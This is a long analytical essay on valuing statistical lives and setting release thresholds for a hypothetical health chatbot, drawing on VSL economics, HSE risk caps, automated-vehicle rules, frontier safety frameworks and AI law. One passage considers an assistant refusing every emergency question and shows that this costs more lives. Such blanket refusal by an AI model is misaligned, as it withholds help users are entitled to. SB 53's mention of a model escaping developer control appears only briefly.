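| Release an entertainment chatbot that kills 50 of its 50 million users a year and saves nobody | Release if the total enjoyment is great enough | Release if the enjoyment is worth the risk to each user | Withhold | Release if the enjoyment is worth the risk to each user |

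A general-purpose chatbot combines the last two kinds of product, because the same model answers medical questions and tells jokes. If the developer can restrict its use for entertainment without losing its use for medical advice, the lives saved by the advice do not justify deaths caused by the entertainment.

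## Putting a price on small risks of death

Moral theories can require a developer to fix a fault when the repair is cheap, but they don't define "cheap". The $2 million safeguard against the drug interaction is an easy case, since it would prevent 20 deaths a year. Suppose the developer has installed it and 30 deaths a year remain. The developer now considers hiring a thousand nurses to check the assistant's answers about possible emergencies, which each year would prevent another 20 deaths and cost $100 million. To decide whether that is too much, economists look at what people will pay to reduce their own risk of death.

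### From small payments to one expected death

Suppose that 100,000 people each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, and each would pay $140 to remove it. If they all paid and the hazard disappeared, one fewer of them would die on average:

$140 per person × 100,000 people = $14,000,000 per expected death prevented

This $14 million total is the value of a statistical life (VSL). It is the sum of the $140 that each person in the group has offered for a very small improvement in safety, and no one person has offered the full amount.

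The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found the term so misleading that it proposed replacing it with "value of mortality risk reduction". EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* explains that the agency would then quote a price per "micro-risk", a one in a million chance of dying. A VSL of $14 million equals $14 per micro-risk. Before any repairs, the health assistant exposed its average user to one micro-risk a year, so the price of that user's risk was $14 a year.

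More exactly, the VSL is the rate at which someone would trade money for a slightly better chance of survival. Take a person with wealth w and a probability p of dying. Let u(w) be the value to that person of being alive with the money, and v(w) the value of leaving it to heirs. Then

VSL = [u(w) − v(w)] / [(1 − p)u′(w) + p v′(w)]

The numerator is how much better it is to live than to die. The denominator is the average value of one more dollar, weighted by the chances of living and dying. A dollar matters less to a rich person, so the VSL rises with wealth. It also rises as p approaches 1, because money is of little use to someone who is about to die. The rate therefore holds only for small changes in risk. A person who would pay $140 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk could not find $14 million to escape certain death, and would almost certainly refuse to die in exchange for that sum.

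### Wage studies and surveys

Most American estimates of the VSL come from wages. Researchers match the pay of thousands of workers to the death rates in their occupations and industries, and use statistics to hold education, experience and other differences constant. They treat the remaining difference in pay as compensation for the risk. If one job carries an extra 1 in 25,000 chance of death each year and pays $560 more than an otherwise similar job, the implied VSL is $560 × 25,000, or $14 million.

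This method works only if workers know the risks and could have taken the safer job. People with few alternatives may accept danger for very little extra pay. Dangerous jobs are often also dirty or exhausting, so part of the $560 may have nothing to do with the risk of death. The people who mind danger least are the most likely to take such jobs, and children and retired people aren't in the data. Some of these problems raise the estimate and others lower it, which makes it hard to correct.

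Surveys can cover people whom wage studies miss and particular causes of death, such as cancer. But tiny probabilities are hard to think about. A respondent might offer $100 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 and the same $100 to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000. The first answer implies a VSL of $10 million and the second $1 million. *The Green Book* (2026), the British Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, warns that survey responses are often biased or inconsistent, and tells officials to use them only when there is no good evidence from people's actual behaviour.

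The resulting estimates vary widely. In its guidelines for economic analysis, the EPA (2024) bases its figure on 26 studies, 21 of them on wages. Their estimates average $10.7 million in 2022 dollars, with a standard deviation of $7.2 million.

### The figures governments use

The highest current American figure, $14.2 million in 2025 dollars, comes from the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). The department raises the figure every year for inflation and growth in real incomes, and in 2012 it was $9.1 million. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses almost the same value. For risks in 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central estimate of $14.1 million and a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million.

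The EPA's $10.7 million would be nearly $12 million at 2025 prices. It is lower mainly because it is old. An EPA (2016) white paper on updating the agency's method gave the value as $4.8 million in 1990 dollars, which is the same amount after adjusting for inflation.

Britain calls its equivalent the value of a prevented fatality. *The Green Book* says this "is not the value of a life" and refers officials to the Department for Transport's *TAG data book* for the current figure. In recent years it has been between £2 million and £3 million, less than a third of the $14 million that the two American departments use. The British figure derives from a small survey from the 1990s, although the Treasury has a low opinion of surveys.

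### The EPA stops pricing deaths from air pollution

American practice has changed since the start of 2025. That year the White House revoked 2023 guidance on how agencies should weigh costs and benefits, and restored the 2003 version. In February 2026 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew guidance, less than two years old, that gave a child's risk twice the weight of an adult's. The commission said that the supporting evidence was weak, that other agencies did not give children's risks double weight, and that doing so might look like a way of inflating benefits to justify rules.

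The EPA (2026) went much further in January, when it announced in its analysis of a rule on gas turbines that it would no longer put a money value on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. Those benefits, mainly prevented deaths, had for decades made up most of the measured benefits of federal regulation. The agency said that its earlier estimates gave the public "a false sense of precision". It cited doubts about the effects of pollution at low concentrations, the use of one national average for the harm done by a ton of emissions, and how to value deaths. It said it would resume valuing the benefits once it is confident in its models.

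For now, a rule's costs are given in dollars but its pollution only in tons. The turbine analysis predicts a net saving of $34 million to $87 million at a 3% discount rate. Its yearly figures for nitrogen oxides add up to between a cut of about 765 tons and a rise of about 220 tons by 2032. Without an estimate of the deaths involved, a reader cannot tell whether the saving would outweigh any harm from the pollution.

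An EPA spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that declining to put a dollar value on health effects is not the same as ignoring them. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) reject the agency's reasons one by one in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*. Hubbell has an interest in the matter, having led the team that built the EPA's software for estimating health benefits, but their comparison with the treatment of costs is persuasive. Cost estimates are uncertain too, and the turbine analysis covers that uncertainty in a few lines and still puts a dollar value on the costs.

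The EPA is right that a single number can hide a lot of uncertainty. The usual remedy is to publish a range, which Hubbell and Krupnick say the agency had done for decades. Publishing no estimate for one side tends to favour the side that still has one. *The Green Book*, published a month later, warns that failing to value changes in fatal risk would "effectively treat human safety as having zero value".

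The retreat is limited to two pollutants. The EPA's general guidelines still recommend a VSL, and both Transportation and HHS updated theirs in March. Outside researchers also still estimate such harms in dollars. In November, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* put the harm from extra air pollution at about $780 billion if the EPA's repeal of standards for cars and power plants goes ahead.

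### Whether to hire the nurses

At $14 million per expected death, the nurses are easily worth their cost:

20 deaths prevented × $14 million = $280 million a year

$280 million − $100 million = $180 million net benefit a year

The developer can also do the calculation per user. With 50 million users, the nurses cost $2 per user and reduce the average user's risk by 0.4 micro-risks, which is worth $5.60 at $14 per micro-risk. Users with typical attitudes to risk would therefore want the developer to hire the nurses even if it added the full cost to their bills.

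The current official values lead to the same decision:

| VSL | Value of preventing 20 deaths | Net benefit after paying $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| $14.2 million (Department of Transportation) | $284 million | $184 million |
| $14.1 million (Kearsley, central) | $282 million | $182 million |
| $10.7 million (EPA, 2022 dollars) | $214 million | $114 million |
| $6.6 million (Kearsley, low) | $132 million | $32 million |
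| $5 million (break-even) | $100 million | $0 |

The break-even point is often the most useful number, because managers can use it to decide without agreeing on an exact VSL. The nurses cost $5 million for each death they prevent, so hiring them is worthwhile at any VSL above that. All the American figures are above $5 million, but a developer that used the British figure would turn the nurses down, since even £3 million is only about $4 million.

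Uncertainty about the number of deaths prevented matters more than uncertainty about the VSL. The forecasting methods available before release can be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If the nurses would prevent only two deaths a year, the cost is $50 million per death prevented, and the proposal fails at every official VSL. If they would prevent 200, the cost is $500,000 per death prevented, and the proposal passes at all of them. The developer would learn more from a short trial with 50 nurses than from debating whether a statistical life is worth $11 million or $14 million.

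At the same prices, the 50 deaths a year that the whole release originally caused come to $700 million, and the 150 it prevented come to $2.1 billion. As with airbags, a large net benefit doesn't justify leaving out an improvement that is worth its cost.

### Mistakes in using the figure

A company's lawyers and accountants are more familiar with other prices, such as court awards and lost earnings, but both are usually much too low for this purpose. Court awards compensate the family after a death, often mainly for lost income and support, while the VSL measures what people would pay beforehand to avoid the danger. Counting only lost earnings would give a retired user's life no value. For someone who earns $60,000 a year and has 20 working years left, lost earnings come to $1.2 million. At that price, preventing 20 deaths would be worth only $24 million, and the developer would not hire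 the nurses.

A related mistake is to count only the money that passes through the company's accounts, which leaves out nearly everything the users gain. Suppose one bereaved family in five sues and wins an average of $3 million. Preventing 20 deaths then saves the company $12 million in damages, so spending $100 million on nurses looks like a loss of $88 million.

Cautious companies can make this mistake too. The developer could prevent the same 20 deaths at almost no cost by having the assistant refuse every question about a possible emergency. But if its answers to those questions also save 60 people by getting them to hospital in time, refusing would lead to 40 more deaths overall, a loss of $560 million that wouldn't appear in the company's accounts either.

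An average risk can mislead when some users are in much more danger than others. Before the developer installed the safeguard, each of the 200,000 people taking both drugs faced a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year, which was worth $1,400 to eliminate. Suppose the only available protection had been a pharmacist's check at $200 per person. A manager who knew only the average risk, worth $14 to eliminate, would have rejected the check as far too expensive, although for these people it was worth seven times its cost.

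It is less clear whether the price itself should vary between groups. If most victims of the assistant's remaining errors are old and ill, some economists would value the years they lose instead of using one sum for every death. HHS does this by dividing its VSL by the number of years that a 40-year-old can expect to live, after discounting later years at 3% a year:

$14.1 million / 23.1 discounted years = $611,000 per year of life

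Ten more years of life come to about 8.5 discounted years, worth $5.2 million, so the nurses, at $5 million per death prevented, are barely worth their cost. With no discounting, a year is worth about $346,000 and ten years $3.5 million, which is less than the nurses cost. At HHS's alternative rate of 7%, a year is worth $1.03 million and ten years about $7.2 million. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (2026), the American economist W. Kip Viscusi estimates from wage data that a year is worth $600,000 to $800,000 at a 3% rate, and also finds that the choice of rate strongly affects the result.

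A developer that used this method could reverse its decision by choosing a different discount rate, which is a good reason to show results for several rates. The EPA avoids the problem by telling its analysts to use one VSL for everybody, whatever their age or income. It once tried an alternative that valued people over 70 at 37% less, but dropped it in 2003 after protests against a "senior death discount".

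The most serious misuse of the VSL is to treat it as the price of killing somebody. Suppose engineers discover that a particular user is about to follow a fatal answer, and they can stop it only by shutting down the service for an hour, at a cost of $15 million. The developer cannot justify keeping the service running by saying that the shutdown costs $1 million more than a life is worth, because the $14 million figure came from people who were each considering a tiny risk. The EPA states that the VSL does not measure what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person, and *The Green Book* says that its values are not for emergencies or rescues. The VSL also doesn't replace limits on how much risk any one person may bear, which apply whatever the price.

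### Viscusi's proposal for companies

Governments developed the VSL to judge their own rules, and private companies don't have to use it. In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015), Viscusi argues that they should. Companies that have put a price on deaths have generally used roughly what they expected to pay in court, which is less than the VSL, and regulators' fines have been too low to make up the difference. In 2014, the American road safety regulator fined General Motors $35 million, then the legal maximum, over a faulty ignition switch. Investigators later linked the switch to 124 deaths, so the fine was about $280,000 per death, although the company went on to pay far more to settle criminal charges and compensate families.

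Viscusi thinks using the government's figure would give companies the right incentive, because they would spend on safety until customers would no longer think more safety worth the money. Regulators would use the same figure to set penalties. Companies that analyzed risks this way would get some legal protection, since many have avoided putting such analyses in writing after juries punished Ford over the Pinto.

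A developer that refuses to name a price still makes the choice. If the health assistant's developer decides against the nurses, it has valued preventing each of those 20 deaths at less than $5 million, even if nobody wrote the number down. Using an official figure at least lets others see when a company has valued its users' lives at a third of what the government would. *Risk and Safety Intelligence Updates*, from Britain's rail safety body RSSB, reports that RSSB's members already use a figure of this kind, the value of preventing a fatality, in their own safety decisions.

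A government that rejects an expensive safety rule saves money for roughly the same public that bears the risk, but a company that rejects an expensive repair may keep the money for its shareholders while its users bear the risk. The VSL is therefore more convincing as a minimum for safety spending than as a point at which a company may stop. The company also supplies all the other numbers in the calculation. Managers who want to avoid a $100 million repair don't have to dispute the official VSL if they can lower the forecast from 20 deaths to five. Legal protection would therefore be reasonable only if outsiders could check the forecast as well as the VSL.

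### Objections to pricing lives

In *Priceless* (2004), Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman argue that lives and money have no common scale, so a sum of the two means very little. Defenders of the VSL answer that it prices small risks, which people often trade for money when they buy a cheaper, less safe car or take a more dangerous job for better pay. This is a good answer for the $5.60 that the nurses are worth to each user, but a weaker one for the $280 million total, because that represents about 20 people who will die.

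Part of the disagreement disappears if the developer is only deciding how to spend a fixed budget, because that doesn't require putting a price on a life. If $100 million can prevent 20 deaths in one way or two in another, the developer should choose the first. It does need a price, or a substitute for one, to decide when to stop spending, so a critic who rejects the VSL has to offer another way to decide. Heinzerling could say that a company should do everything it can afford, but this rule would require the richest companies to spend the most and a nearly bankrupt one to spend very little, even if its product was just as dangerous.

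The objection about income is harder to answer. HHS assumes that the VSL rises in proportion to earnings. Under that rule, the VSL would be $1.4 million in a country with a tenth of American incomes, and the nurses would be worth hiring for American users but not for users there, even if the danger were identical. The Center for Progressive Reform's *As the VSL Turns…* complains that technical jargon hides moral decisions in debates over the VSL, and scaling the VSL to income across countries is a clear example of such a decision.

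The economists' reply depends on who pays. If users in the poorer country had to cover the full cost of the nurses, forcing them to buy safety at American prices would leave them with less money for food or medicine that might save more lives. If the developer pays out of its worldwide profits, the reply fails, and there is little reason to protect its richer users better. Within the United States, agencies already use one average value for rich and poor. A developer could do the same for all its users.

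A total also does not show who gains and who loses. The EPA concedes this about cost-benefit analysis in general. A policy passes the test if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers, even if they never do. If five users died instead of the five pedestrians among the assistant's original 50 victims, the total would be the same, but most people would think the change mattered. Analysts can partly address this by reporting the deaths of users and bystanders separately, as they would deaths caused and deaths prevented.

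Wage studies also rely on a kind of consent that the pedestrians never gave. A worker who takes a dangerous job for higher pay has agreed to a trade, even if the alternatives were poor. At $14 million per death, each pedestrian's risk is valued at 70 cents a year, which they are not paid. That figure may also be too low, because people generally demand more money to accept a new danger than they would pay to remove an old one, and the pedestrians' danger is new. The developer could therefore value each of their deaths at more than $14 million when it decides how prominently to warn users against driving after taking a sedative.

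## Choosing the limit for release

A developer can use a price on risk to judge whether one more repair is worth its cost, but not whether the remaining danger is too great to release the system. For that decision it needs a release threshold, a rule for when it may release a system and when it must restrict or withdraw it. The developer should set this threshold before seeing its test results, because afterward it can always choose one that the system has met.

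Thresholds usually limit one of four things: the risk to any one person, the total number of deaths, the harm compared with a human doing the same job, or the harm beyond what existing tools already cause. A product can pass one of these tests and fail another.

### Capping each person's risk

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, has long used caps on individual risk. Its 2001 policy document *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* divides risks into three regions. If an activity gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year, HSE regards the risk as unacceptable whatever the benefits, apart from exceptional cases. The limit for workers is 1 in 1,000. A risk below 1 in a million a year is "broadly acceptable" for both groups. HSE tolerates a risk between those limits only if the people responsible assess it properly, keep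 it as low as reasonably practicable and review it periodically.

Before any repairs, the health assistant's annual risk is at the lower boundary, 1 in a million, for its average user and at the upper boundary, 1 in 10,000, for the 200,000 people who take both interacting drugs. The developer should apply the cap to the most exposed group it can reasonably identify, not to the average user.

HSE faced the same problem with gas. In the late 1990s the average person in Great Britain had a 1 in 1,510,000 chance each year of dying from a fire, explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning caused by gas. That risk was within the broadly acceptable region, but HSE still took firm enforcement action, partly because some landlords were avoiding cheap safety checks and putting their tenants at greater risk.

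A cap on individual risk also does not account for how many people are exposed. The gas figure amounted to roughly 38 deaths a year among about 57 million people. Among a billion chatbot users, the 1 in a million risk that HSE calls broadly acceptable would mean 1,000 deaths a year, and a risk of 1 in 10,000 would mean 100,000. HSE accepts that small individual risks can add up to a total that the public will not tolerate.

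The caps are also lenient. HSE says they "rarely bite", because it derived them from the activities that are hardest to control. In 1999–2000 a British construction worker's risk of death was about 1 in 21,000, less than a twentieth of the limit for workers. A developer that aimed only to keep every user's risk below 1 in 10,000 would be setting an easy target.

### Reducing risk below the cap

Most of the pressure to do better comes from a separate legal duty to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them. According to *ALARP "at a glance"*, HSE's guide for its own staff, HSE presumes that the employer will take the precaution and, unlike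 in ordinary cost-benefit analysis, can insist on it even when it costs more than the benefit is worth. There is no fixed ratio of cost to benefit, but the larger the initial risk, the more an employer must be willing to spend.

Under this British duty, a developer would probably have to hire the thousand nurses, who looked too expensive because they cost $5 million per death prevented and the official British price is about $4 million. A cost 25% above the benefit is hardly a gross disproportion.

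HSE usually judges what is reasonable by established good practice. If a new technology has none of its own, HSE tells its staff to apply existing good practice where it fits, then look for further ways to reduce the risk and presume that the employer will adopt them. One company's unusually high standard does not automatically become everyone's duty. HSE also accepts that bringing old factory equipment up to modern standards may cost too much, but a company that hosts its own model could rarely make that argument, because it can replace the model for every user at once.

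Some people would still die even with full compliance. HSE tells its staff to expect accidents even where an employer has done everything the duty requires, and calls this "an uncomfortable thought".

### Capping total deaths

HSE also proposes to treat the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if an accident that kills 50 or more people is likely to happen there more than once in 5,000 years. This limit comes from a study of the chemical and fuel plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers judged the risk from those plants to be just tolerable after improvements.

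Suppose the assistant has a 5% chance each year of a hidden fault that kills 1,000 people, instead of making scattered errors. That is 250 times the likelihood that the HSE limit allows. The comparison gives a sense of scale but does not settle whether the risk is too high, because HSE says the limit applies directly only to major industrial sites. The benefits also differ, since people living beside a chemical plant may gain little from the plant, whereas the assistant saves the lives of many of its users.

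The limit covers only deaths in a single event, so it would not count the assistant's 50 deaths if they happened one at a time. A cap on all deaths in a year would count them, but it would be unfair to products with many users. Under a cap of ten deaths a year, the assistant's developer would have to turn away 40 million of its 50 million users, and the assistant would save 30 lives instead of 150. If four other companies then served those 40 million people with identical products, all five companies would comply, but their products would together cause the same 50 deaths. An absolute cap makes more sense for disasters from which a society could not easily recover than for scattered accidents.

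### Matching a careful and competent human

Britain has chosen to judge the safety of self-driving cars by comparison with human drivers. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make the cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer than they would be without the cars. The UK Government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, proposes to set the standard at the level of a careful and competent driver and no higher. The consultation closes on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

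The Law Commissions, which advise on reforming the law, had offered three options for how safe a self-driving car should be: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. The government points out that a careful and competent driver is better than the average one. Waymo mostly compares its cars with average drivers, so its results show that the cars are safer overall than the average driver, but not necessarily that they meet the British standard.

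Some members of the public suggested a numerical target, such as a set percentage reduction in collisions. The UK Government decided against it because British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results, police records are unreliable in some areas, and nobody can count a car's crashes before authorising it. The draft instead describes behaviour that examiners can test, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to bad weather. This is sensible given the shortage of data, but it could miss a rare fault that the whole fleet shares. The Act also requires ministers to monitor the cars and report on them every year.

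The government rejected a higher standard partly because, if approval takes longer, people will go on dying in crashes that the cars would have prevented. Some respondents thought the proposed standard was unambitious. In an earlier consultation, 56% supported it and 39% opposed it. Average risk can fall while the risk to one group rises, so the draft also asks that cars avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk" to any group of road users, which means that fewer deaths among passengers would not excuse more deaths among cyclists.

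The right human comparison is harder to choose for the health assistant. A careful pharmacist would notice the drug interaction, so the unrepaired assistant falls short of that standard. But without the assistant, many users would have searched the web or done nothing instead of asking a pharmacist, and compared with that, the assistant saves 100 lives a year. If the law required both professional competence and an overall improvement, as the Act does for cars, those lives would be lost each year until the assistant met the professional standard. The double test suits cars better because most self-driving journeys replace journeys that a human would have driven.

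### Counting only the added risk

A marginal-risk threshold applies only to the danger that a release adds to a baseline. This prevents pointless restrictions, because a model that refuses to give information anyone can find in a library protects few people.

The number of deaths the assistant adds depends heavily on the baseline. It adds 50 a year compared with a world without AI, but only ten compared with the rival chatbots that most of its users would otherwise use. If the developer's previous version caused 45 deaths a year, the new one adds only five compared with that version. A company that can choose its baseline after the tests may choose the one that makes its product look safest.

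A baseline that includes competitors can also rise over time. Suppose ten companies in turn each release a model that is 10% more dangerous than the last. Each can truthfully say that it added little, but the tenth model is about 2.6 times as dangerous as the original (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6). If the original caused 50 deaths a year, the tenth would cause about 130.

A fixed baseline avoids the drift. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI used the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for judging how much a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. But the framework also allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic reserved a similar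 right in its May 2025 policy.

| Threshold | Whom or what it protects | What it misses | The unrepaired assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on individual risk | People in unusual danger | The total number of deaths | On the limit for people taking both drugs |
| Cap on large accidents | The public, from disasters | Deaths that happen one at a time | Passes if its errors are unrelated |
| Human baseline | People who would otherwise rely on a competent human | People who would otherwise have no help | Worse than a pharmacist on the drug interaction, better than what most users would do |
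| Marginal risk | Access to products that add little danger | A gradual rise in the baseline | Adds 50, 10 or 5 deaths, depending on the baseline |

### What AI companies have committed to

Since a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. The frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds, which describe dangerous things a model might be able to do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. When a model reaches a threshold, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels".

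A company can test for a capability before release, which is an advantage over counting deaths. But a capability threshold does not limit risk directly, because the number of deaths also depends on how many people try to misuse the model, how often the safeguards stop them, and how often they would have succeeded without the model.

The frameworks also concentrate on disasters. OpenAI's April 2025 version defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The deaths did not have to happen in one incident, but the framework tracked only dangers that met further conditions, including that the harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. Thousands of separate deaths from poor medical advice would probably not qualify. A company may have other tests for such advice, as OpenAI does for conversations about suicide, but they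 are not part of the thresholds used to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

The most detailed review of these policies is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could weaken standards across the industry.

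The scores warrant some caution because the reviewers worked at SaferAI, whose researchers also helped develop the benchmark, and they assessed what companies had written rather than what they did. Companies have also revised their frameworks since. But a company that combined the best existing commitments from all twelve would have scored 54%, so impossible demands do not fully explain the low scores.

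Engineers from older safety-critical industries object to how AI companies argue that their systems are safe, as well as to the wording. Many AI companies plan to justify releases with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticizes AI researchers for usually writing these arguments only once a model exists, and for relying on not having found problems with it. Engineers make an aircraft engine safe by reducing its dangers throughout its design, not just by checking that test flights don't crash. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that new AI safety practices often fit badly with established risk management and may undermine it.

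### How the law counts deaths

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The model must also have done one of a few listed things, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) summarises as helping to create or release weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

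None of the 50 deaths the assistant causes each year would count, because each is a separate incident and bad medical advice is not on the list. With a billion users and the same death rate, it would kill 1,000 people a year and still pose no catastrophic risk under the Act. Even a hidden fault that killed 1,000 people at once would probably fall outside the definition.

An earlier draft, described in MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, set the threshold at more than 100 people but let the harm arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Running a chatbot for a year might just count as a course of conduct, although the draft also required a dangerous capability. The final Act halved that threshold but made it harder to add victims together.

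There is a reasonable case for counting by incident. SB 53 targets disasters too large for courts and insurers to handle afterwards, while ordinary product liability covers individual deaths. That division works only if families can connect a death with the product, and many families of statistical victims will never be able to.

SB 53 also contains a marginal-risk test. It excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in a substantially similar form, unless the source is another AI model of the same general kind. This exception stops a company from excusing a risk by pointing to another company's model. The test does not fully deal with a model that turns scattered public facts into clear instructions, since people could disagree about whether the instructions are "substantially similar" to those facts.

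New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version covered the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, a narrower test than California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to SB 53, so the June text is not a reliable guide to current law.

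European law is better suited to scattered harm. The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk partly by a model's reach and whether its effects can spread "at scale", and does not require the harm to come from a single incident. It also treats one death caused by an AI system as a serious incident. Companies that follow the Code of Practice to comply with the Act define levels of risk and explain which they consider acceptable, but the Code does not set the acceptable level.

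The Code also calls for "state of the art" methods of modelling risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, reports that the Code doesn't define the phrase and that experts don't agree on what it means. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail and estimate the chance of each, but a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to make a complete list. Two companies could both follow the Code and reach very different estimates for the same model.

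### Deaths that nobody can predict

Suppose that one product is almost certain to kill 1,000 people next year, while another has a 1% chance of killing 100,000 and otherwise kills nobody. Expected deaths are the same:

1,000 × 100% = 1,000

100,000 × 1% = 1,000

*Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones* (Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt, 2017) argues that people usually take more care to prevent predictable deaths than unpredictable ones. The victims are statistical in both cases, so sympathy for a known person cannot explain the difference.

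One explanation is that small probabilities are hard to estimate, and common methods tend to give estimates that are too low. If the risk stayed at 1% a year, there would be a 61% chance of going 50 years without a disaster. Someone who judged by experience would then think the product perfectly safe.

Companies may also have rational reasons to treat the risk as smaller than it is. Suppose a company has $5 billion and would owe $3 million for each death. The predictable deaths would cost it $3 billion. The disaster would bring claims of $300 billion, but the company could pay only $5 billion before going bankrupt, so its expected loss is 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million. On financial grounds alone, preventing the predictable deaths is worth 60 times as much to the company as preventing the disaster.

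A disaster that looks unlikely to one company may be likely for society. If 100 companies each ran an independent 1% annual risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a year would be 63%. Lipsitch and colleagues therefore regard the lack of protection as a market failure, and suggest regulation or compulsory liability insurance. An insurer would charge the company for more of the risk, although few insurers could pay $300 billion either.

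They also argue that there is no ethical reason to treat the two kinds of death differently. That follows if every expected death counts equally, but not on every moral theory. Otsuka's version of contractualism would give the objection to the disaster only a hundredth of the weight. Others might consider the disaster worse, because 100,000 deaths at once could overwhelm hospitals and destroy whole communities.

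SB 53 and the company frameworks focus far more on unlikely disasters than on scattered deaths. This looks like the opposite bias, but the extra attention may not protect people from disasters. If companies haven't clearly defined how large a chance of disaster they will accept, their frameworks may cover the danger at length and still permit it.

### Whether to wait for a repair

Before any repairs, the assistant causes 50 deaths a year, including 20 from the drug interaction its developer has found. Retraining the model will take three months. If retraining prevented all 20 of those deaths and 10 of the others, the assistant would still prevent 150 deaths a year but cause only 20, for a net saving of 130.

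The developer has four options. It can release the assistant and never repair it, wait until the repair is ready, release now and repair later, or release now to everyone except the 200,000 people who take both drugs, who can join after the repair. While they are excluded, the assistant causes 30 deaths a year and prevents 149.4, because the excluded group gives up its small share of the 150 lives saved. These are the net lives saved in the first year:

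Release unrepaired: 150 − 50 = 100

Wait: 9/12 × 130 = 97.5

Release, then repair: (3/12 × 100) + (9/12 × 130) = 122.5

Exclude, then repair: (3/12 × 119.4) + (9/12 × 130) ≈ 127

| Option | Deaths caused | Deaths prevented | Net lives saved | Deaths from the drug interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release unrepaired | 50 | 150 | 100 | 20 |
| Wait for the repair | 15 | 112.5 | 97.5 | 0 |
| Release, then repair | 27.5 | 150 | 122.5 | 5 |
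| Exclude the group, then repair | 22.5 | 149.9 | 127.4 | 0 |

Waiting causes the fewest deaths but saves the fewest lives overall, because 37.5 people whom the assistant would have saved die during the delay. Excluding the group saves the most lives overall and also keeps individual risk within the cap. If the developer can exclude the group cheaply, the duty to take reasonably practicable precautions would also require it.

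The figures assume that all 50 million people start using the assistant on the first day, that its benefits begin at once, and that the estimates of harm and benefit are right. They also assume that engineers work as fast after a release as before it. That may be optimistic, since a company has less reason to hurry once its product is earning money. Waiting overtakes an unrepaired release after about 13 months, so releasing early would have no advantage if the repair took 13 months instead of three.

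Releasing the unrepaired assistant to everyone is better than waiting for the repair only if the assistant prevents more deaths than it causes. If it prevented 40 deaths a year instead of 150, each month of unrestricted release would cause more deaths than it prevented. Excluding the group would still be best, because among everyone else the assistant would prevent about 40 deaths and cause 30.

The exclusion does not have to be accurate. The developer might ask users about their medicines and turn away anyone who seems to take both drugs. Excluding the right people for three months saves about five lives, and each person excluded by mistake loses a tiny expected benefit. The developer could wrongly turn away about eight million people before those losses cancelled out the gain. The gain would disappear much sooner if the excluded people went to a rival with the same fault.

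Delay can matter even more when a product improves through use. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared allowing self-driving cars on the road when they were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all their scenarios, and in many it saved over half a million more lives in the long term. Their model assumed that experience on the road would help make the cars safer.

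Publishing the weights can reverse the ranking, because the developer cannot make people install the repaired version. If half the users kept the old version, then after the repair an early release would save 115 lives a year instead of 130. It would still have saved more lives in total than waiting by the end of the first year, but fewer after about 23 months.

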